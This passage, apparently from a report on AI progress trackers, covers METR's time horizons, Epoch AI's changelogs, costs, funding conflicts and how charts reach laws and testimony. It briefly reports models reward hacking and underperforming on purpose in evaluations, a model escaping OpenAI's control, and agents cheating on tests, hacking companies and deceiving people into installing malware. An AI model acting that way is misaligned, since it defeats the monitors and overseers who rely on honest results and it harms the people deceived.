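Epoch AI documented the FrontierMath correction well, with the date, the number of problems changed in each part and a link to the old version. The changelog for its models database is much thinner. Epoch AI has made three entries:

| Date | Main changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2024 | Confidence labels now stand for 90% intervals | Definition |
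| May 2, 2025 | "Clarified" the rule for frontier models; new power formula for models that predate modern data centres | Possibly definition; method of estimation |
| July 22, 2025 | Documentation extended from notable models to all models | Scope of the documentation |

Readers can do little with the May 2025 entry because it gives no numbers. "Clarified" could mean that Epoch AI only reworded the rule, or that some models gained or lost frontier status. The entry also omits the old power formula and the names of the affected models. Older data centres generally used more electricity for cooling, so the new formula probably raised the estimates for early models. If cooling added 50% to a model's power use instead of the 8% in Epoch AI's 2025 factors, its estimate would rise by 39%. Someone comparing a chart from April 2025 with one from June could mistake that rise for a finding about early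 AI.

The changelog also omits more important changes, such as the higher citation threshold and the narrower definition of a frontier model. It mainly records changes to the documentation, so a user who wants to know why a model's compute estimate changed has to compare two downloaded copies of the data.

### Making errors easy to find

Outsiders can find a mistake only if they can repeat the calculation, and they can measure its effect only if the old version still exists. The main trackers meet these conditions to different degrees.

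| Tracker | What outsiders can check | Old versions | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Analysis code and run results, but few of the tasks | TH1 results kept beside TH1.1 | Dated log with very short entries |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable database with notes on many models | FrontierMath version 1 kept | Detailed for FrontierMath, sparse for the database |
| AI Index | Raw data behind the charts | Annual editions | Footnote dating its copy of Epoch AI's data |
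| Our World in Data | Chart data and notes on processing | Dated, archived copies to cite | Dates of the last and next updates |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores, but many questions or answers are private | Numbered index versions | Changelog on its site |

METR is the strongest on sharing code and data, but publishing files doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the right part of them. METR had a public repository by January 2026, but the penalty remained until March.

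Our World in Data's archived charts let a reader see exactly what an article's author saw, even if the live chart has since changed. Stanford HAI's dated footnote helps in the same way, but updating the data isn't enough if the text still describes the old numbers, as it does in Stanford HAI's revised report.

The cheapest improvement for most trackers would be a better log. METR's entry for March 3 could have read:

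> We removed a penalty that made the fitted curves too flat. This changes all horizons and the trends based on them. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours, down from 14.5 hours.

An entry like this takes a few minutes to write, and anyone who searches for "14.5 hours" can find it. People who cite a tracker can help by giving the version and the date they read it. A reader who saw "about 14.5 hours (TH1.1, read on February 20, 2026)" could compare the date with METR's log and see that a correction came eleven days later.

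## Keeping a tracker running

A figure can become misleading even if nobody made a mistake, because newer models have overtaken the ones it describes. Keeping a tracker current takes staff, money and, for some measurements, people willing to spend weeks on a test task.

### How quickly figures go out of date

The AI Index comes out each April and the State of AI Report each autumn, while databases and leaderboards change continually. The cost of waiting depends on how fast the quantity grows. If it doubles every d months, a figure that is a months old understates the current level by a factor of

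2^(a/d)

METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months, so a nine-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The table compares this with doubling times of seven months, which is roughly that of AI computing power, and 24 months, for a hypothetical slow-moving quantity.

| Age of figure | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 24 months |
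|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times too low | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

An annual report is therefore adequate for the last column and poor for the first.

The formula is better for deciding whether a figure is too old to quote than for updating it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, from which the formula predicts 68 hours by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. Barry's shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes, from which the formula predicts 47 hours. The doubling time is also uncertain. With the TH1.1 doubling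 times of 2.9 and 4.3 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 8.6 or 4.3 over the nine months.

Forecasts based on these figures also go out of date. On January 14, 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) projected week-long tasks for some time in 2027 and month-long tasks for 2028, assuming a doubling every six or seven months. If Faisal's report is right, AI reached week-long tasks (40 hours) in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, month-long tasks (160 hours) would follow just over seven months later, in mid-2027.

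Publishing quickly leaves staff less time to check their work. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 20% too high. But METR corrected it eleven days later, whereas an annual report might have left the error until its next edition.

Updating a tracker frequently doesn't help if its source is slow to update. Epoch AI can refresh its page of time horizons every day, but the numbers are only as recent as METR's last measurement. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, and published TH2 on November 20. At the current rate, horizons grow about 3.5-fold between those dates.

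### What one measurement takes

METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which limits how often it can publish. For an unreleased model, staff first set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the software connection. For an open-weight model, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, since most of the tasks are private. Only then can they begin the practice tasks and the roughly 1,000 scored runs.

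The reward-hacking review is hard to speed up because several people look at each suspicious run. If the automatic checks flag 5% of 1,000 runs and three reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every flagged run, the review takes 50 hours of work for one model. Models may also underperform on purpose, and METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes improvements to the automated monitors that check for both this and cheating.

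METR's log lists just over 20 models in the 14 months to May 2026. Artificial Analysis, whose tests need no human completion times, had tested more than 500 models by August 2026. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

In May 2026, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The only xAI model in its log was Grok 4, added almost ten months earlier. Because METR had not measured xAI's newer models, someone comparing companies on the chart could easily conclude that xAI had stopped improving.

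### Why longer tasks cost more

Testing a model costs much less than timing people on long tasks. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. The table extends this to 16 tasks with four attempts at each, which is about METR's typical number per task.

| Human time per task | One attempt | 16 tasks, four attempts each |
|---|---|---|
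| 8 hours | $400 | $25,600 |
| 40 hours | $2,000 | $128,000 |
| 160 hours | $8,000 | $512,000 |
| 1,600 hours | $80,000 | $5.1 million |

These are minimum costs, because they assume that every attempt succeeds.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, tasks have to become about ten times longer each year to stay ahead of the models, going from 160 hours to 1,600, for example, and the cost of timing people grows at the same rate. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR asked donors for on the order of $5 million for all of its capabilities research in 2026, which a single set of 1,600-hour tasks would use up.

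Finding people to do the tasks may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. People are also increasingly reluctant to work without AI. In a separate METR study of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. METR now considers the study's method unreliable.

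A few more long tasks wouldn't eliminate the noise. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the original estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. New tasks can also become too easy before they are ready. Models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a set of programming projects that would take people weeks, while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it.

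METR has already stopped timing people on most of its new tasks. According to Faisal, the human times in TH2 are mostly estimates. Using estimates makes a longer suite affordable, but it moves much of the uncertainty from the models' results to the scale used to measure them.

### Cheaper ways to rate a task

One substitute is to ask an AI how long a task would take a person. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving each task's description and some reference examples to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to separate long tasks from medium ones.

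Liu and colleagues do better by predicting human time from the pattern of AI successes and failures. Their formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it gives a difficulty b to each task instead of each benchmark. Using METR's tasks, for which human times already exist, they then fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time h:

log h = slope × b + intercept

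Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours. The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times. On Cybench, 92% of the predicted times were between half and twice those of the fastest human competitors.

The method also works well when results are missing. When Liu and colleagues randomly deleted half of their data, the new difficulty estimates still correlated at 0.97 with the originals. A tracker could therefore need fewer model runs as well as less human timing.

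The method works worst on the hardest tasks, where METR most needs it. If every model fails a task, the results show that it is harder than anything the models can do, but not by how much. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. They can estimate human times for tasks at or below the frontier, but a suite for next year's models needs tasks well above it. Estimating times for those tasks would still require extending the line beyond the human times that METR has collected.

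Liu and colleagues also find that horizons double about every six months. This result is only partly independent of METR's trend, though they regard it as independent validation. They use additional benchmarks but rely on METR's human times to convert gains in ability into hours, so an error in that conversion would affect both trends.

Cost is another possible measure of difficulty. A tracker could let people use AI, rather than asking them to work without it, and add their pay to the AI bill. This would fit how people work, and it could cover projects that involve several people. But the cost falls as AI improves. Suppose a task now takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour plus $300 of AI use, for a total of $2,300. A year later it might take four hours and $200 of AI use, or $600. The task would look about a quarter as hard even though it hadn't changed. A tracker could avoid this by fixing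 each task's cost at a stated date and keeping the 2026 and 2027 sets separate, but it would then have to link the two sets, as index-makers do with old and new benchmarks.

### Who pays

The organisations behind the main trackers get their money in different ways, and few publish the amounts spent on a particular chart.

| Tracker | Main sources of money | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Philanthropy and supporting partners | Some partners develop the models it covers |
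| State of AI Report | Air Street Capital | Its author invests in AI companies |
| Epoch AI's databases | Donations and commissioned work | OpenAI commissioned one of its benchmarks |
| METR's time horizons | Donations; sought about $5 million for each of three programmes in 2026 | Needs companies' cooperation to study unreleased models |
| Arena | Investors, including a $200 million round in October 2026, and sales of evaluations | Has a commercial interest in the industry it ranks |
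| Artificial Analysis | Private investors, among other sources | Its investors may also back AI companies |
| Our World in Data | Grants and donations | Relies on data from organisations with their own interests |

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It advises them on their safety policies and tests some models before release, so it could lose information if it fell out with a company. The terms of access can also limit what readers learn. For its study of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It did so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that most of the best evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

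The time-horizon chart is less exposed to this problem. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. Outsiders can recalculate the horizon from the published results.

Reliance on donors could create the opposite bias, since a steep chart makes research on the dangers of AI seem more urgent. METR's staff don't seem to want to exploit that. When Opus 4.6 appeared far above the trend, METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", according to Lee.

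### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about a tracker's funding concerns Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding in a revised version of the paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

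Critics objected in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open, and explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

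Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other 250 than on these 50, that would suggest an unfair advantage. But with only 50 problems in the set and a success rate of about 40%, the gap would have to be around 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

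When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had used more computing power in its test, so the gap between the two results doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But it shows why it matters who runs the test. Keeping the funding secret was harder to defend than the funding itself, since a company can reasonably pay for a difficult benchmark as long as contributors and readers know.

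### Trackers that stopped

When a tracker closes, its old data usually survive, but the people who relied on its updates have to find a replacement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started its AI Progress Measurement project in June 2017. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser put benchmark results and charts in a public notebook that volunteers could extend. The first AI Index used some of the notebook's data later that year. Eckersley left the foundation in 2018, and the notebook fell behind the research.

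Papers with Code imported the foundation's tables and became a much larger successor. It kept rankings for thousands of benchmarks, and volunteers added many of the results. Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, closed it in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub. Copies of the data remain available. Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers with Meta's support, but the page did not take over the benchmark tables. Trackers that had drawn on the site, such as Epoch AI, had to look elsewhere for new results.

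Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025 because its staff judged that the current version was becoming obsolete and could encourage developers to chase scores that no longer mattered. The leaderboard had run the same tests on more than 13,000 open-weight models since 2023, except that staff replaced the original tests with harder ones in June 2024, after models began to score near the maximum. The results are still online, but developers of small open-weight models lost a free, independent test that many companies that run commercial trackers have little reason to provide.

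## How tracker charts enter laws, testimony and government reports

A tracker's chart can reach policymakers through a government report, testimony to a legislature or a politician's speech. Lawmakers can also cite it in a bill's findings, the opening section that gives the reasons for the law. However, a law can set a threshold for training compute without relying on a chart.

### The International AI Safety Report

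The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The report makes no policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes three charts based on Epoch AI's data (benchmark scores, training compute and AI companies' revenue) and one from METR. Fox, who helped write the report, calls METR's chart "a key reference" for it in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

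Some people from the trackers also worked on the report. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the writing group, and Raymond Perrault, who co-chairs the AI Index, was an informal reviewer. Their involvement probably helped the report describe the data accurately, but it also means the report doesn't independently confirm the trackers' figures.

The METR chart in the report shows 80% time horizons, which are much shorter than the 50% horizons METR usually puts first. The table compares METR's definition with five descriptions of METR's results, four from the report and one from a Senate speech.

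| Where | Wording | Qualifications kept | Qualifications lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's definition | Human time of the tasks that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate | All | None |
| Safety Report, chart caption | Software tasks, timed on human professionals, that agents complete with 80% success | Software, human time, success rate | That the figure is a prediction from a fitted curve |
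| Safety Report, chapter on future capabilities | "Well-specified" 30-minute software tasks, completed "around 80% of the time" | Software, human time, success rate | That the figure is a prediction from a fitted curve |
| Safety Report, background chapter | The "complexity" of software benchmark tasks doubles about every seven months | Software, benchmark tasks | Human time, success rate |
| Safety Report, list of key developments | Agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour | Software, human time | Success rate |
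| Senate speech, February 2026 | The length of tasks AI can complete "is doubling roughly every 7 months" | METR's name | Software, human time, success rate |

"Reliably" is the most questionable word in the report's descriptions, because an agent with an 80% success rate fails one task in five. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the benchmark doesn't reproduce the incomplete information and limited resources of real software work. Both warnings are in the chapter on future capabilities, which fewer people will read than the list at the front.

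The sentence is still literally defensible because of the word "some". An agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so it probably completes some half-hour tasks every time. But a manager doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. It would be clearer to write that agents complete about four in five well-specified software tasks of that length.

### Figures that had already changed

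Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and several of their figures soon went out of date. They wrote that the best agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of up to 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as their report, had the same success rate on tasks of about 71 minutes.

They also cited a METR study in which AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. By the end of February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that more recent models sped developers up materially. The old figures therefore understated what the latest models could do, although the word "reliably" overstated it.

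The report also included a forecast in which experts gave models a 50% chance of scoring 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Epoch AI later found so many errors in the benchmark that it now treats 57% as the highest possible score on the original version of the first three tiers. No model could have reached 75% on the original undergraduate-level problems unless they had far fewer errors than the others.

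The report's summaries and chapters can also give different numbers. The key points on future capabilities say the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. The text of the same chapter says it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend of five times a year continues. The two figures may cover different periods, since growth at that rate gives a factor of 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. Even so, someone who reads only the key points will see a figure 24 times smaller than the one in the text.

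### A speech in the Senate

On February 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders cited METR's doubling time in a speech on AI as evidence that AI companies were making their models smarter (Congressional Record, 2026). He gave it one sentence and began the next with "And it is not just what AI companies are saying", which could leave a listener thinking that METR is an AI company.

Most of the speech was about jobs, so the missing qualifications matter. Without the word "software", the figure seems to cover every kind of work, an inference METR warns against. But Sanders didn't exaggerate the speed. Seven months was close to METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019, and longer than the 4.3 months it had found for models released since 2023.

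Sanders also said, without naming a source, that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion (10^27) calculations. That was plausible, since Bengio and colleagues put the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 FLOP, and at a growth rate of five times a year, compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. But Sanders used the number to illustrate the scale of the data, which is measured separately from the number of calculations.

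At the end of the speech, Sanders promised a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) followed on March 25. Its findings consist mainly of statements by company executives and AI scientists, and they cite neither METR nor any other tracker. They name Bengio as a supporter of prohibiting superintelligence.

The bill sets numerical thresholds for buildings, not models. One way to qualify as an AI data centre is to have a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. With the power factors Epoch AI used for 2025, 20 megawatts would run about 14,500 chips of 700 watts each. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly figures on each site's energy use, water use and emissions. It doesn't use trackers' data, but it would give them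 better figures for much of what they now estimate.

### A capability index in House testimony

A witness can use a tracker's chart to support a claim that is not in the tracker. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified on April 16, 2026, to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His written testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), reproduces a chart of the best American and Chinese scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and puts China about seven months behind.

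Mahmood names the index and gives the date of its last update. A footnote cites the Epoch AI analysis behind the seven-month figure. The analysis's title shows that the figure is an average since 2023, but Mahmood's main text omits "on average" and gives no range.

Mahmood's inference from the chart is the larger problem. Mahmood argues in the testimony that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the steady gap, and that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce it. But the gap between any two countries stays steady if they improve at the same rate. China could lag steadily because it has fewer advanced chips, or because its developers need time to adopt published American methods.

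The dates don't fit the argument well either. The seven-month average goes back to 2023, but Mahmood places the first highly publicised distillation attack in early 2025. Chinese developers may have distilled American models unnoticed before then, but the chart can't show that. The testimony has better evidence of distillation, including Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood also concedes that how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI is hard to estimate.

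Three days before the hearing, Stanford HAI had described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", based on Arena ratings. The two descriptions can both be accurate because Arena and the ECI measure different things. A politician can therefore cite the ECI to stress China's weakness or Arena to stress the threat it poses.

### A government's own time horizons

Governments can also measure AI progress themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calculates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The change raises the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

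AISI kept more of the qualifications than Sanders did. It gave the success rate, described its task suite as narrow and said that each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens. It also warned that the fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend, and AISI left open whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

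A faulty METR task wouldn't affect these figures, but they aren't completely independent of METR's, because AISI also uses human time to measure difficulty.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute, according to Third Way, an American think tank. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model, and a developer can usually predict whether a planned training run will exceed it.

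Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, the developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using other evidence such as its test results or number of users.

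| Training compute | Where it applies | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate text, images or video |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Helps define a frontier model |

California's law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover a small company that trains one very large model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these two state laws, along with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, share priorities with international rules. The emerging consensus is that developers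 should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. At the central rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A developer could match the first models above the EU's threshold while staying far below it. This is a good reason for the Commission to have the power to designate models below the threshold.

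### Why the number of models above a line grows so fast

Epoch AI's estimates let outsiders count the models that exceed a legal threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the count doubled about every five and a half months.

Such a count grows quickly even if developers don't release more models each year. In this invented example, they release 20 large models a year. The largest has just reached the threshold, and the others are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale down to a hundredth of its size. If compute grows fivefold a year, the whole group moves up by log10(5), or about 0.7 factors of ten. The group spans two factors of ten, so after t years the share of new models above the line is

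0.7 × t / 2, up to a maximum of 1

| Years after the largest model reaches the line | New models above it that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 |
| 3 | 20 | 41 |

The total also never falls, because a model stays on the list after its developer withdraws it. By the third year of the example, every new model exceeds the threshold, including one with a hundredth of the leader's compute. Dozens of models can therefore be above the threshold when far fewer are at the frontier.

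Epoch AI's count also differs from the number of models a law covers. The EU's rules apply only to models on the EU market, and California's strictest duties depend on revenue. The count gives a rough idea of how much work a regulator will have, but the estimates behind it are too imprecise to settle whether a law covers a model near its threshold.

### The argument over relying on one chart

Officials want a simple measure because the alternative is hard to use. Bengio and colleagues describe "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources", with no widely accepted way to classify what AI can do. METR's chart gives one number in a familiar unit. By April 2026 it had become "an industry wide obsession", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Nguyen and Fithian cite Jacob Steinhardt's suggestion that the chart could guide strategy on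 AI risk as the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, did on climate.

Nguyen and Fithian point out a weakness in the comparison. Carbon dioxide concentration is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate whose meaning depends on the tasks. They list questions users of such a measure should ask, beginning with whether the tasks represent real work. They assume the answer is yes so that they can study other questions. Someone who uses the chart to predict job losses can't make that assumption, because it is the main point in dispute.

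The critics are right about predictions of this kind, but their objections don't rule out quoting the chart. The essential qualifications fit into one sentence:

METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person. It finds that the length of the tasks AI agents complete about half the time has doubled every seven months since 2019.

This is only about seven words longer than the sentence Sanders used. It would still need updating, because Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November 2026.

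### Being cited and changing a decision

Nguyen and Fithian write, without giving a source, that METR's chart "helped catalyze advocacy for a slowdown" before the summer of 2026, including by Bengio and Sanders. The Senate speech does show that Sanders knew the figure and found it persuasive before he proposed the moratorium.

Sanders would probably have proposed the moratorium without METR's figure. In the speech where he cited it, he also described conversations with researchers in California and with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and quoted several executives who expected AI to replace most workers. Many of those quotations reappeared in the bill four weeks later, but the figure didn't.

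By the summer, politicians were putting more emphasis on incidents. A letter from Sanders (2026) to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10 opened with new viruses created by AI and OpenAI's loss of control over a model. On September 3, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanded a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued the same day, begins with agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

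Incidents also led METR's president, Chris Painter, to testify on September 30 at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's well-known chart may have helped it get the invitation, but the subject was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and how to anticipate similar ones.

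A draft bill that changed after a briefing on a chart, or an official who said a particular figure had decided the matter, would be stronger evidence of influence. Compute thresholds come closest to a number that directly changes a decision, because crossing one creates legal duties. But those duties depend on the model's actual compute, which the developer knows and a tracker usually has to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate could still prompt a regulator to question a developer that had not notified the regulator.
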